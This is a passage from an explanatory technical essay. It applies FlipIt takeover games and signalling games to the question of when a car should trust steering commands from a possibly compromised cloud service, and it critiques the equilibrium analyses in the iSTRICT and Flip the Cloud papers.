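The two costs are linked. If a reset restores software with the same flaw, the attacker can reuse its exploit and retake the cloud at almost no cost. If the reset also fixes the flaw, the attacker has to find or buy another exploit. Suppose a password change costs the defender 1 and leaves the attacker's cost at 1, while a full rebuild with patched software costs the defender 2 and raises the attacker's cost to 5. Choosing the rebuild over the password change lowers *p* from 0.25 to 0.1 and raises the defender's payoff from 2 to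 3.2.

### When the attacker learns the schedule

A periodic defence works against an attacker who cannot see it. But a move reveals who held the service, so an attacker who gets in several times can work out when the resets happen. *QFlip* (2019), a paper on learning to play the game by trial and error, reports that van Dijk and colleagues found that a greedy adaptive strategy, which uses such feedback, is dominant against periodic opponents.

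Suppose the defender resets the service once a month and the attacker also moves once a month. If the resets are regular, an attacker who doesn't know the schedule holds the service half of the time, while one who knows it can move just after each reset and hold the service all the time. If the defender instead resets at random moments, still once a month on average, so that past resets don't help predict the next one, the attacker holds the service 63% of the time. Random resets are therefore worse than regular ones against an attacker who doesn't know the schedule, but much better against one who does.

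Being observed can also help the defender. In the running example, a defender who announces slightly more than one reset a month makes every takeover a loss for an attacker who knows the rate but not the dates. The attacker stays away, *p* falls to zero, and the defender's payoff rises from 2 to almost 3. If the attacker can also see each reset as it happens, the defender needs slightly more than two resets a month to deter it, and the defender's payoff falls back to about 2. The attacker has to believe the announcement, even though the defender could save money by skipping resets once the attacker has gone.

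*Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) studies a defender whose moves are fully observable, when both sides have limited resources. There, periodic defence and attacks at independent random intervals are best responses to each other, even if either player can adapt. The paper also gives an algorithm for finding an announced defence arbitrarily close to the best one. A regular schedule is therefore not always a mistake, but a designer who relies on *f*_A/(2*f*_D) should keep the reset dates secret.

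### When the defender misjudges the attacker

In *iSTRICT*, Pawlick and colleagues assume that each player knows its own value and cost and that both know the formula for the shares, and they conclude that the players need not communicate. This seems inconsistent with the equilibrium, in which how often the defender moves depends only on the attacker's value and cost. To choose that frequency, the defender must either know those numbers or observe how often the attacker moves, and the defender can't see the attacker's moves in FlipIt.

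A small error in the defender's estimates can change *p* a lot. Suppose the defender resets once a month and believes the service is worth 2 to the attacker. The attacker stays away if the true value is slightly lower, but if it is slightly higher, every takeover earns a profit, and the attacker speeds up until it moves more often than the defender.

| Monthly value to the attacker | *p* in equilibrium | *p* if the defender keeps to one reset a month |
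|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2.1 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A 5% error in the attacker's value thus doubles the probability of compromise. As a precaution, the defender could reset 10% more often than the formula requires, which would cost 0.1 a month and deter any attacker who values the service at less than 2.2. The equilibrium figure applies to two well-informed players, so the car's designer should treat it as the middle of a wide range.

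### Resets that fail and insiders who help

In FlipIt, each reset restores complete control. Collins and colleagues instead let a reset fail with some probability, which they set to 20% in their simulations. At that rate, if neither player changes how often it moves, the attacker's share in the running example rises from 0.25 to 0.36, because some takeovers now last into the next month or the one after.

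An insider can also make a service worth less to the defender without taking it over. Jiao and colleagues distinguish malicious insiders, who steal for themselves, corrupt insiders, whom the attacker pays, and inadvertent insiders, who click on a phishing link or misconfigure a system. The insider spoils a fraction *γ* of the service while the defender controls it. If the defender still moves more often than the attacker, the probability of compromise becomes the earlier result divided by (1 − *γ*).

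With *γ* = 0.25, *p* in the running example rises from a quarter to a third. During the two thirds of the time when the defender holds the cloud, a quarter of the signals the car receives are also bad. Half of all its signals are therefore untrustworthy, twice the share that FlipIt predicts without the insider.

A defender rarely knows what type of insider it has, so Jiao and colleagues solve the game for a defender who knows only the probability of each type. They tested the result on rented cloud servers that passed measurements to a remote Kalman filter. While in control, the attacker reversed the sign of each innovation, which the threshold rule for measurements would not detect because the size stays the same. Over 36 simulations in which the insider's type changed quickly, the strategy for an unknown insider earned the defender a total of 8.7, against 5.3 for strategies that assumed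 a particular type, and its estimation error was about 13% lower.

The comparison makes the new strategy look better than it is. Jiao and colleagues change the attacker's behaviour along with the defender's, and with the costs they chose, their formulas give the defender the same reset rate in both cases. The improvement comes from their assumption that the attacker attacks up to four times less often. The experiment shows how much damage an insider can do to a cloud-fed estimate, but it gives little guidance on how a defender should respond.

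### Takeovers that depend on what the machine is doing

Control of the steering service is worth more to an attacker when cars are driving fast on icy roads than when they are parked. FlipIt gives control the same value at all times. *FlipDyn* (Banik and Bopardikar, 2022) includes the physical machine in the game. At each step, either player can try to take control, at a cost that can depend on the machine's state. If only one tries, that player controls the machine at the next step. If both try, whoever had control keeps it. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

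Their payoff table gives a simple rule for steps when the defender is in control. The stake *S* is the extra future loss to the defender if the attacker takes over now. If *S* is larger than both takeover costs, the attacker tries with probability *c*_D/*S*, and the defender guards with probability 1 − *c*_A/*S*. With costs of 1 and a stake of 4, the attacker tries a quarter of the time, the defender guards three quarters of the time, and a takeover succeeds in one step out of 16. With a stake of 10, it succeeds in one step out of 100. Higher stakes therefore make takeovers rarer, but only if the defender sees the danger and can act at that moment. A carmaker that reinstalls its software once a month can't respond that quickly, so an attacker can choose the snowy morning, and *p* is higher than its average on such mornings.

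*FlipDyn with Control* (Banik and Bopardikar, 2023) extends the game so that the players also choose how to steer the machine once they control it. For a machine whose state is a single number, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the takeover probabilities do not depend on the state, because the stake and the takeover costs grow in proportion. For machines with more dimensions, such as the car with its deviation and heading, the paper gives only approximate strategies and bounds. The players can also infer from a feedback signal who is in control, so the model leaves out the hidden attacker that makes the car's decision difficult, and FlipDyn is better at showing when *p* should vary than at estimating it. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) adapts the framework to a person and an autopilot who share a goal.

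### Networks and intrusion alerts

A real cloud service runs on many connected computers, and its owner usually has intrusion detectors. Collins and colleagues add both to FlipIt. At each step, a compromised computer can infect its neighbours, the defender cleans some of the computers, and each computer's detector gives a reading that may be wrong. The defender uses these readings to update the probability that each computer is compromised.

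Suppose the steering server has a 25% chance of being compromised, and its one neighbour has a 50% chance and would pass an infection on with probability 10%. Including the neighbour raises the server's chance to about 29%. If the detector catches 80% of compromises and raises a false alarm on 20% of clean machines, then by Bayes' rule an alert raises the chance to 62%, and no alert lowers it to 9%. The car could use this updated chance instead of a fixed *p*, if it can receive the figure over a channel that the attacker does not control.

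The exact calculation has to consider every combination of clean and compromised computers, which took hours for 14 computers. Collins and colleagues instead track one probability per computer, treating the computers as independent. In simulations, this shortcut stayed close to the exact method on small networks and judged about 93% of computers correctly on ring-shaped networks of up to 300. The simulated defender knew the detectors' error rates and the infection probabilities exactly. Nobody knows these values for a new attack, and a patient attacker will prefer methods that the detectors miss.

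### Estimating *p* from past intrusions

Records of earlier intrusions give an estimate that needs no assumptions about anyone's motives. The *dwell time* is how long an intruder stays before somebody notices. The share of time under compromise is the number of intrusions per year multiplied by the average dwell time in years.

Suppose a carmaker has found five intrusions in ten years, lasting 5, 8, 12, 40 and 300 days. Together they lasted 365 days, so *p* is 0.1. Using the median stay of 12 days instead of the average would give *p* = 0.016, about a sixth of the correct figure, because one long intrusion accounts for most of the time. A designer who has only a published industry median will usually underestimate *p* in this way.

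The records are also incomplete. They leave out undiscovered intrusions, which may well include the longest. Dwell time is counted only until discovery, but the attacker keeps control until the clean-up is finished. A company with a true rate of 0.3 intrusions a year has a 5% chance of seeing none in ten years, so a clean record doesn't rule out that rate. If intrusions last 73 days on average, that rate means a *p* of 0.06. Industry figures can also be too high, because they include intrusions into office computers that never reach anything like a steering service.

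A designer can combine the two methods by taking the attack rate from the records and the reset rate from the defender's schedule. One takeover every two years and one complete reset a month give *p* = *f*_A/(2*f*_D) = 1/48, or about 0.02, without any guess about values or costs. The monthly resets cut short the long takeovers that dominate the historical average.

This estimate holds only while attackers behave as they did before. If the carmaker has never let the cloud steer, its records come from a time when the service was worth little to anyone who wanted to cause a crash. Once the cars obey the cloud, the service is worth more to such an attacker, and the old attack rate no longer applies. FlipIt can account for this change because its formula includes the attacker's value. In the combined model, that value comes from the signalling game. Before letting the cars obey commands, the designer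 should therefore calculate *p* using the value the service will have once they do, and use the records to check whether the calculated attack rate is plausible.

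## Deciding when a signal is worth obeying

Whether the car should obey a command depends on how often commands come from the attacker (*p*), how much an honest command helps, and how much harm a false one can do. In *Flip the Cloud*, Pawlick and colleagues combine these factors by treating each command as a move in a signalling game.

### The game between the cloud and the car

*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) reworks the best-known signalling game, Michael Spence's 1973 job market model. A worker, the sender, knows their own ability. An employer, the receiver, sets the wage after seeing only how much education the worker has.

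The attacker controls the cloud service with probability *p*, and the defender controls it with probability 1 − *p*. These are the two *types* of sender. Whoever controls the service sends the car a low-risk or high-risk message, which the car obeys or refuses without knowing who sent it.

Before acting, the car can use Bayes' rule to revise its belief about the sender. Suppose the attacker sends a message of kind *m* with probability *a*(*m*), and the defender with probability *d*(*m*). The probability that the attacker sent it is then

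*μ*(*m*) = *p a*(*m*) / (*p a*(*m*) + (1 − *p*) *d*(*m*))

Suppose *p* = 0.25, and the attacker sends high-risk messages 60% of the time and the defender 10% of the time. A high-risk message raises the car's belief that the attacker controls the cloud to 0.67, and a low-risk one lowers it to 0.13. *Zero-Trust Cyber Resilience* (Ge and Zhu, 2023) describes the same step in terms of trust. The cloud's trust score starts at 1 − *p*, and the device updates it using the strategies it expects each type to follow.

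A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* is a set of plans and beliefs that meets three conditions:

- Each type of sender chooses the message that gives it the highest payoff, given how the car responds to each kind of message.
- The car responds to each kind of message in the way that gives it the highest expected payoff, given its belief after that message. This includes messages that neither sender ever sends.
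- The car's beliefs follow Bayes' rule for every message that somebody sends. For a message that nobody sends, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the car may hold any belief.

### The trust benefit and the threshold

Take one kind of message, say low-risk commands. Let *G* be the car's gain from obeying an honest command instead of steering itself, and let *L* be its loss from obeying an attacker's command instead of steering itself. If the attacker sent the command with probability *p*, the car's expected gain from obeying is

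trust benefit = (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*

This falls as *p* rises, and it reaches zero when (1 − *p*)*G* = *pL*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *G* = *p*(*G* + *L*), so the trust threshold is

*p\** = *G*/(*G* + *L*)

Suppose that *G* = 1 and *L* = 9 for low-risk commands. Then *p\** = 0.1. At *p* = 0.05 the trust benefit is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, so the car obeys. At *p* = 0.25 it is 0.75 − 2.25 = −1.5, so the car refuses. Both values of *p* come from the earlier FlipIt example.

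High-risk commands have their own gain, loss and threshold. On an ordinary road the car's own steering is rarely far wrong, so an honest command to steer very differently may gain little, say *G* = 0.4, while an attacker's could do slightly more harm, say *L* = 9.6. The threshold is then 0.04, so at *p* = 0.05 the car obeys low-risk commands and refuses high-risk ones.

*G* and *L* can be measured in any shared unit, because only their ratio matters. The estimate of *L* needs the most care, because it depends on rare disasters. If the true loss from a false low-risk command is 18 instead of 9, the threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.053, and a car at *p* = 0.05 should still obey, but only by a small margin.

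The formula applies only if *G* and *L* are both positive. If *G* is zero or less, the car should never obey. If *L* is zero or less, it should always obey, no matter how often the attacker is in control. The worked example in *Flip the Cloud* assumes that *L* is zero or less for low-risk messages. This is plausible only if the limit on those messages is so tight, or the local controller so poor, that even an attacker's command is an improvement.

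*Game Theory for Cyber Deception* (Pawlick, 2018) applies the trust threshold to measurements in addition to the innovation threshold, so the device rejects even low-risk measurements when the risk of compromise is too high.

### Getting the gain and the loss from control cost

*iSTRICT* takes the car's payoffs from the quality of its driving. The controller in that paper minimises a quadratic cost *J*, which for a single car steering in a lane can take the form

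*J* = expected sum over all time steps of (*q*₁*z*² + *q*₂*θ*² + *rδ*²)

with an extra term for the state at the end. The weights *q*₁, *q*₂ and *r* set how much the designer minds being off centre, pointing the wrong way and steering hard. Squaring means that one large error costs more than several small ones.

To find *G* and *L*, the designer simulates the same stretch of road three times, with the car first obeying an honest service, then steering itself, then obeying an attacker. Suppose the costs are 9, 18 and 250. The cost when the car steers itself is the same whoever sent the command, so one run covers refusing the honest service and refusing the attacker.

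The next step turns each cost into a utility, which is another word for a payoff. Pawlick and colleagues print the conversion in *iSTRICT* as

*u* = (*v*_max − *v*_min)e^(−*βJ*) + *v*_max

where *v*_max and *v*_min are the highest and lowest possible utilities and *β* sets how quickly utility falls with cost. This cannot be right, because a perfect run (*J* = 0) would score above the maximum and a disastrous one would score the maximum itself. The last term should be the minimum:

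*u* = (*v*_max − *v*_min)e^(−*βJ*) + *v*_min

The slip adds the same constant to every utility, so it cancels when the designer subtracts one utility from another and does not affect *G*, *L* or *p\**.

With *v*_max = 12, *v*_min = 0 and *β* = 0.01, the three runs score about 11, 10 and 1. This gives *G* ≈ 1 and *L* ≈ 9, the numbers in the running example. The maximum and minimum drop out of the threshold, but *β* does not:

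| Conversion | Trust threshold *p\** |
|---|---|
| None (differences in raw cost) | 0.037 |
| *β* = 0.001 | 0.042 |
| *β* = 0.01 | 0.095 |
| *β* = 0.1 | 0.59 |

The exponential levels off at high cost. With a large *β*, a poor drive already scores close to the minimum, so a crash can hardly score worse, and the car appears to have little to lose by obeying. The same simulations can therefore support refusing at *p* = 0.05 or obeying at *p* = 0.5, depending on *β*. A designer should not pick *β* for convenience. One way to set it is to decide how many slightly worse drives to accept in order to avoid one drive under an attacker's control, then choose the *β* that gives that ratio of *L* to *G*.

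A single simulation of each case is not enough either. *iSTRICT* reports ten runs in which two vehicles kept trusting a position signal that an attacker often controlled. The cost ranged from 94,400 to 4,182,600, and three of the runs made up 84% of the total. Since the game's payoffs are expected utilities, the designer should convert each run's cost to a utility before averaging. Averaging the costs first makes trust look worse than the chosen utility implies.

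The threshold also depends on road conditions. Suppose snow hides the lane markings and the cost of the car's own steering rises from 18 to 100, while the other two costs stay the same. With *β* = 0.01, *G* rises to about 6.6, *L* falls to about 3.4, and the threshold rises to 0.66. A car that refuses at *p* = 0.25 on a clear road should then obey. But *p* may be higher in snow, so the designer should not combine a threshold calculated for snow with an estimate of *p* made for clear weather.

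For the attacker's run, the designer should simulate the most damaging signal that still counts as low-risk, so the result depends on the limit *τ*. In the roadworks example, the car should be half a metre further left, but its own controller lacks that information. Suppose the cost is the square of the car's distance in metres from the correct line. If the car steers itself, the cost is 0.25. With *τ* = 0.02, an honest service can move the car 0.4 m left, which cuts the cost to 0.01, and an attacker can move it 0.4 m right, which raises the cost to 0.81. The gain is 0.24, the loss is 0.56, and the threshold is 0.30. Halving *τ* cuts the gain to 0.16 and the loss to 0.24, which raises the threshold to 0.40, so a tighter limit makes low-risk commands easier to trust but less useful.

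### Why the attacker copies the defender

In Spence's job market, the message can reveal the sender's type because education costs able workers less, and in Zeng's version it costs them half as much. An able worker can therefore study just long enough that a less able one would not find it worthwhile to do the same. In the cloud, an attacker can send the same low-risk command as the defender at no greater cost.

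*Flip the Cloud* makes four assumptions about what the players want. The car gains by obeying an honest low-risk message and loses by obeying an attacker's high-risk one. Both senders prefer any message the car obeys to any message it refuses. The attacker would rather have the car obey a high-risk message than a low-risk one.

In a *separating equilibrium*, the two types send different messages, so each message identifies its sender. Suppose the defender sends low-risk messages and the attacker sends high-risk ones. The car then refuses high-risk messages, so the attacker does better by switching to low-risk ones, and these strategies are not an equilibrium.

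Suppose instead that the defender sends high-risk messages and the attacker sends low-risk ones. If the car obeys high-risk messages, the attacker switches to them, since it prefers them even when the car obeys both kinds. If the car obeys only low-risk messages, the defender switches to those. The arrangement is stable only if the car refuses both, because then neither sender gains by switching. The car refuses both when the defender's high-risk messages are not worth obeying and the attacker's low-risk ones do harm. This is the only separating equilibrium in the paper, and it is useless to everyone. The car knows who controls the cloud but still steers itself, and the defender cannot help by sending a low-risk message, because the car would take it for the attacker's.

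This outcome also requires that a sender not care which kind of message the car refuses, a condition the 2015 paper leaves unstated. *iSTRICT* states it by setting the value of every refused message to zero, and concludes that whenever both senders gain something from the game and neither chooses at random, they send the same kind of message. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) reaches a similar result for any sender that wants to deceive a receiver trying to guess its type.

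In a *pooling equilibrium*, both types send the same message, so *a*(*m*) and *d*(*m*) are both 1 and Bayes' rule gives *μ* = *p*. Because the message gives no information about who sent it, the car has to rely on its estimate of how often the attacker controls the cloud. A rule of rejecting high-risk messages still helps the car, because the attacker then has to send low-risk ones, which do less damage.

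An honest service would send what the road requires, rather than choose messages for their effect on the car's beliefs. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) similarly models honest machines on a network as sending signals that depend on operating conditions, not strategy. Suppose the carmaker's service sends a high-risk command 2% of the time, for reasons such as roadworks. At *p* = 0.05, if an attacker sends only high-risk commands, each one would raise the car's belief that it is dealing with an attacker to 0.72. If the attacker sends them only 2% of the time, that belief stays at 0.05. To copy the honest service, an attacker therefore has to match how often the service sends each kind of message.

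The two labels also leave out detail. An attacker whose low-risk commands always push in the same direction may reveal itself over time, and signalling games with evidence account for such clues.

### The pooling equilibria

Pawlick and colleagues find six pooling equilibria in *Flip the Cloud*. One of them requires the attacker to keep sending low-risk messages even if the car would obey high-risk ones, which contradicts one of the paper's assumptions. Two others differ only in why the senders keep to high-risk messages, and the table combines them.

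| Both senders send | The car | Trust benefit of that message at *p* | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | obeys | Zero or more | The car would refuse a high-risk message |
| Low-risk | refuses | Negative | The car would refuse a high-risk message too |
| High-risk | obeys | Zero or more | The defender also prefers high-risk messages, or the car would refuse a low-risk one |
| High-risk | refuses | Negative | The car would refuse a low-risk message too |

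The last column covers messages that nobody sends in that equilibrium, so the car's response to them depends on a belief that Bayes' rule does not determine. Several rows can therefore hold at the same value of *p*. At *p* = 0.02 in the running example, the car could obey low-risk messages and refuse high-risk ones, or it could obey high-risk ones because both senders use them.

The paper's worked example also lists the outcome in the last row, but that outcome cannot occur in the example. The example assumes that the car gains from obeying a low-risk message whoever sent it, so no belief would make the car refuse one. The mistake does not affect the equilibrium the paper selects.

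### Choosing among the equilibria

Game theorists use selection rules to choose among equilibria. Both papers use a rule called first-mover advantage. Under this rule, if both types of sender prefer the same equilibrium, they will play it, because they act before the car does.

*iSTRICT* adds Cho and Kreps's 1987 *intuitive criterion*. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) explains that, after an unexpected message, the receiver should rule out every sender type that would be worse off sending it than in equilibrium, whatever the receiver then believed. The rule applies only if some type could benefit from the message.

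The papers nevertheless select different equilibria when *p* is small, because they make different assumptions about what the defender wants. In the 2015 example, both senders send high-risk messages and the device obeys, while in *iSTRICT* both send low-risk messages.

The 2015 example assumes that the defender, like the attacker, would rather have the device obey a high-risk message than a low-risk one. So when *p* is low enough for the device to obey high-risk messages, the senders' first-mover advantage selects that outcome. Once *p* passes the high-risk threshold, they send low-risk messages instead. Exactly at the threshold, the device is indifferent between obeying and not obeying, and the paper assumes that the senders choose low-risk messages.

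*iSTRICT* assumes that the defender prefers low-risk messages because it wants normal operation, while the attacker prefers high-risk messages because it wants damage. Since the senders disagree, first-mover advantage cannot determine which equilibrium they reach. Suppose both send high-risk messages and the device obeys, and then a low-risk message arrives. The attacker could only lose by sending it, because it already has its preferred outcome, but the defender could gain. The device should therefore conclude that the defender sent it, and obey. Knowing this, the defender switches to low-risk messages, and the high-risk equilibrium no longer holds.

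The same reasoning supports the low-risk equilibrium, in which both send low-risk messages. If a high-risk message arrives, only the attacker could have gained by sending it, so the device refuses to act on it.

Applied to the car, with thresholds of 0.1 for low-risk commands and 0.04 for high-risk ones, the two assumptions lead to these outcomes:

| Probability of compromise | Defender prefers high-risk commands | Defender prefers low-risk commands |
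|---|---|---|
| Below 0.04 | Both send high-risk commands and the car obeys | Both send low-risk commands and the car obeys |
| 0.04 to 0.1 | Both send low-risk commands and the car obeys | Both send low-risk commands and the car obeys |
| Above 0.1 | The car refuses everything | The car refuses everything |

Joseph Stiglitz pointed out a well-known weakness of the intuitive criterion. It revises the receiver's belief about the unexpected message but not about the expected one. If the defender switched to low-risk messages, the device should also conclude that any remaining high-risk message came from the attacker. Zeng's alternative, *persuasiveness*, accounts for such changes by testing which types would move to a rival equilibrium and whether the others would follow once the receiver noticed.

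Under *iSTRICT*'s assumption, the defender switches to low-risk messages, the device stops obeying high-risk ones, and the attacker has to switch too. If the attacker instead switches to high-risk messages, the remaining low-risk ones become more trustworthy, so the defender has no reason to follow. Under the 2015 assumption, both senders prefer the high-risk equilibrium from the start. Zeng's test therefore selects the same equilibrium as each paper, so the choice of selection rule does not explain why the papers differ.

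The right assumption for a car depends on what its service is for. A service that fine-tunes the steering is most useful for small corrections, which fits *iSTRICT*. A service that warns of roadworks or a lorry round the bend is most useful when the car's own view is badly wrong, so its best commands are high-risk. In the running example, however, the car still benefits more from trusting low-risk commands. At *p* = 0.02, its trust benefit is 0.8 for low-risk commands and 0.2 for high-risk ones.

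### How much depends on messages that nobody sends

The rule for low-risk commands does not depend on such beliefs as long as both senders use low-risk commands. The car sees these commands all the time, holds belief *p* about them, and compares *p* with 0.1.

The rule for high-risk commands needs more support. If *p* is between 0.04 and 0.1, the car can refuse a high-risk command without assuming anything about who would send one, because *p* alone is above the threshold. Below 0.04, it can refuse only if it treats the command itself as evidence of an attacker. At *p* = 0.02, receiving the command must at least double the car's estimate of the probability of an attacker.

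This is justified under *iSTRICT*'s assumption, where only the attacker could gain from a high-risk command, but not under the 2015 assumption, where either sender could. *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (2017) points out that when either type could gain, the intuitive criterion does not show which type is more likely.

Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*, offer another way to form a belief about the sender, based on which type would be more willing to try the message. Suppose that having the car obey a low-risk command is worth 1 to the attacker and 3 to the defender, and that a high-risk one is worth 4 to either. If the car is sure to obey low-risk commands, trying a high-risk one is worthwhile for the attacker when the car would obey it more than a quarter of the time, and for the defender only above three quarters. Patient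 attackers would therefore experiment with high-risk commands more than patient defenders would, and receivers would learn that such a command should not lower their suspicion.

That is too weak to guarantee refusal, because it only requires the car to assign the attacker a probability of at least 0.02, and refusing requires at least 0.04. A stricter rule called D1 would put all the probability on the attacker. In Fudenberg and He's simplest model, the receiver also sees after each round which type sent which message, whereas a carmaker learns that only when somebody discovers a takeover.

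The designer can reduce the dependence on guesswork by programming the car to refuse high-risk commands and making that policy known. Both senders then have to use low-risk commands, whatever the car would otherwise have believed. However, the car can no longer act on any honest warning that needs a large correction.

The alternative is to measure how often the honest service sends high-risk commands, so that Bayes' rule applies to them too. If *p* = 0.02 and 2% of the honest service's commands are high-risk, a high-risk command raises the car's belief above 0.04 only if the attacker sends them more than about 4% of the time. If the car always obeyed high-risk commands, the attacker would send nothing else, but if it never obeyed them, the attacker would stop sending them and the car would have no reason to refuse. In equilibrium, the car therefore obeys them only some of the time. With the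 values above, it obeys a quarter of them, which leaves the attacker indifferent between the two kinds of command.

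## Solving for trust and compromise together

The estimate of *p* and the decision to trust the service depend on each other. The more readily the cars obey the service, the more it is worth to an attacker. That leads to more attacks, which raise *p*, and *p* determines whether the cars should obey.

In the running example, the service is worth 2 a month to the attacker and 4 to the defender when the cars obey every low-risk command, and FlipIt gives *p* = 0.25. That is above the trust threshold of 0.1, so the car should refuse them. Once it refuses, the service is worth nothing to the attacker, who leaves. *p* falls to zero, and the car should obey again. A designer who does the two calculations in turn never reaches an answer. (The car refuses high-risk commands throughout, so both senders keep to low-risk ones.)

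### The telemarketer cycle

Pawlick calls this pattern the telemarketer cycle, presumably because unwanted sales calls follow it. When people answer calls from unknown numbers, sales calls become profitable and more telemarketers call. People then stop answering, the telemarketers give up, and after a quiet period people start to answer again.

In *iSTRICT*, Pawlick and colleagues predict a *limit cycle*, a loop that repeats without settling down. It starts when new malware makes it much easier for an attacker to take over a remote position signal. The probability of compromise rises from 0.03 to 0.10, and the vehicles do best to ignore the signal. The attacker then has no reason to keep control of it, so the vehicles can trust it again and the attacks resume.

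Whether a car gains or loses over the cycle depends on how fast each side reacts. Suppose the carmaker reviews its policy once a year, and its cars obey commands for a year after any year without attacks. While the attackers stay away, the car gains 1 per command. Once they return and *p* is back at 0.25, it loses an average of 1.5 per command. The car gains overall only if the attackers take more than about seven months to return, and an attacker who has kept a working exploit will return sooner.

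The quiet phase is also less safe in practice than in the model. FlipIt sets *p* to zero once the service is worthless to the attacker, but a real attacker who has stopped attempting new takeovers may still have access from the last one. If the defender stops its resets at the same time, the attacker keeps that access and can use it once the cars obey again. The carmaker should therefore do a complete reset before letting them do so.

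### An equilibrium for both games at once

*Flip the Cloud* introduced a solution concept for this kind of loop. Pawlick and colleagues first called it the Gestalt equilibrium and later the *Gestalt Nash equilibrium*. A gestalt is a whole that differs from the mere combination of its parts.

The definition uses two mappings, rules that turn an input into an output. The signalling game supplies the mapping *T*_S. Its input is a probability of compromise, and its output is what control of the service is worth to the attacker and the defender when everyone plays an equilibrium of the signalling game. There may be several such pairs of values, because a signalling game can have several equilibria. FlipIt supplies the mapping *T*_F, which turns a pair of values into a probability of compromise. A Gestalt Nash equilibrium consists of a probability *p* and values *v*_A and *v*_D for which both of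 these hold:

(*v*_A, *v*_D) is one of the pairs in *T*_S(*p*)

*p* = *T*_F(*v*_A, *v*_D)

Applying one mapping after the other turns a pair of values into a set of pairs. At the equilibrium, this set includes the original pair, which is then called a *fixed point*. For example, 6 is a fixed point of the rule "halve the number and add 3" because applying the rule to 6 gives 6.

Game theorists usually solve a game with several stages by working backwards from the last stage, but that method needs later players to know what happened earlier. The car never learns who won the contest for the cloud, and the attacker and defender choose their rates in advance. Pawlick and colleagues therefore require each game to be in equilibrium given the result of the other. This also keeps the two games separate, so if the carmaker finds a cheaper way to reset its servers, the designer has to recalculate *T*_F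 but can keep *T*_S.

Suppose a takeover costs the attacker 5 instead of 1. If the cars obey every low-risk command, the values are 2 and 4, and FlipIt gives *p* = 0.05. That is below 0.1, so the cars should obey, as assumed. The two results are consistent with each other, so this is a Gestalt Nash equilibrium.

*iSTRICT* gives an algorithm that searches for an equilibrium in much the same way. It solves the signalling game, passes the values to FlipIt, passes the new *p* back, and stops when *p* no longer changes. It finished in four rounds in an example with four cloud services, but a takeover in that example cost between 8 and 400 times as much as a reset. In the car example with the attacker's cost at 1, the same procedure never stops, because *p* keeps alternating between 0.25 and 0.

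### The proof that an equilibrium exists

*Flip the Cloud* does not establish when an equilibrium exists. In its worked example, the value of the service jumps at the *p* where both senders switch from high-risk to low-risk signals, and this jump can prevent an equilibrium. Suppose the switch happens at *p* = 0.4, and FlipIt gives *p* = 0.5 when the senders use high-risk signals and *p* = 0.25 when they use low-risk ones. Then there is no equilibrium, because the senders use high-risk signals only when *p* is below 0.4 and low-risk signals only when *p* is above it.

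In *iSTRICT*, Pawlick and colleagues set out to prove that an equilibrium always exists under five assumptions, most of them familiar from the signalling game. The senders earn nothing from ignored signals (A1). The attacker prefers high-risk signals and the defender low-risk ones, and an obeyed low-risk signal is worth more to the defender than to the attacker (A2). The device should refuse the attacker's high-risk signal (A3) and obey the defender's low-risk one (A4). Whoever the sender is, the device does better obeying a low-risk signal than a high-risk one (A5). Both senders then use low-risk signals, which the device obeys when *p* is below *p\** and refuses when it is above.

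The proof uses the ratio *r* = *v*_A/*v*_D because *p* in FlipIt depends on the two values only through this ratio. When both players have the same costs, *p* equals *r*/2 for *r* ≤ 1, and it rises smoothly with *r*.

The signalling game gives *r* for each *p*. In the car example, *r* is 2/4 = 0.5 when *p* is below 0.1. When *p* is above 0.1, the car refuses, both values are zero, and Pawlick and colleagues set the ratio *r* to zero. At exactly 0.1 the car is indifferent, so it may obey with any probability *q*, called the *trust rate*. In the proof, *r* takes every value from 0 to 0.5 as *q* runs from 0 to 1.

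On a graph with *p* on the horizontal axis and *r* on the vertical axis, the signalling game's curve is then a step that stays at 0.5 up to *p* = 0.1, drops vertically to zero, and stays there. The FlipIt curve rises continuously from the origin, so it must cross the step. The equilibrium is the point where they cross, which is either on the upper flat part of the step or on the vertical drop.

With several cloud services the graph has too many dimensions to draw, so the proof relies on *Kakutani's fixed-point theorem*, which John Nash also used to show that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium. The theorem concerns a mapping that may return a whole set of outputs for each input. It guarantees a fixed point if four conditions hold:

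- The possible inputs form a set that is bounded, includes its own edges and has no holes or dents.
- The mapping returns at least one output for every input, and all outputs lie within the set of possible inputs.
- The mapping has a *closed graph*. If a series of input-output pairs approaches some limit, then that limit is an input-output pair too.
- The outputs for each input form a *convex* set, which contains everything between any two of its members.

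The vertical drop matters because of the last condition. Without the drop, the outputs at *p* = 0.1 would be only 0 and 0.5, and the FlipIt curve could pass between them.

Pawlick and colleagues conclude that *p* is at most *p\** in every equilibrium, whatever attacks and resets cost. If *p* stayed above *p\**, the device would ignore the service, the attacker would gain nothing and leave, and *p* would fall. They say a device can guarantee this limit by trusting strategically, even if its cloud provider is badly protected.

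### Partial trust does not lower *p* if ignored signals are worth nothing

Putting assumption A1 into the FlipIt formulas, a check the paper leaves out, shows that both the proof and the cap fail. If the car obeys a share *q* of the commands and the senders earn nothing from the rest, a month in control is worth 2*q* to the attacker and 4*q* to the defender. The trust rate cancels out, so the ratio is 2*q*/4*q* = 0.5 for every *q* above zero.

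With costs of 1, the FlipIt formulas give *q* resets and (2*q*)²/(2 × 4*q*) = *q*/2 takeovers a month, so the attacker's share of the time is *f*_A/(2*f*_D) = 0.25, however small *q* is. If the car obeys one command in seven instead of every command, the attacker breaks in once every 14 months instead of every two, but the defender resets the service once every seven months instead of every month. The attacker's share stays the same because takeovers are rarer but last longer.

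*iSTRICT* argues that under partial trust the attacker's frequency falls between its frequencies under full trust and no trust, and that *p* therefore also falls between its values in those two cases. The claim about frequency is correct, but the claim about *p* holds only if the defender does not slow down too.

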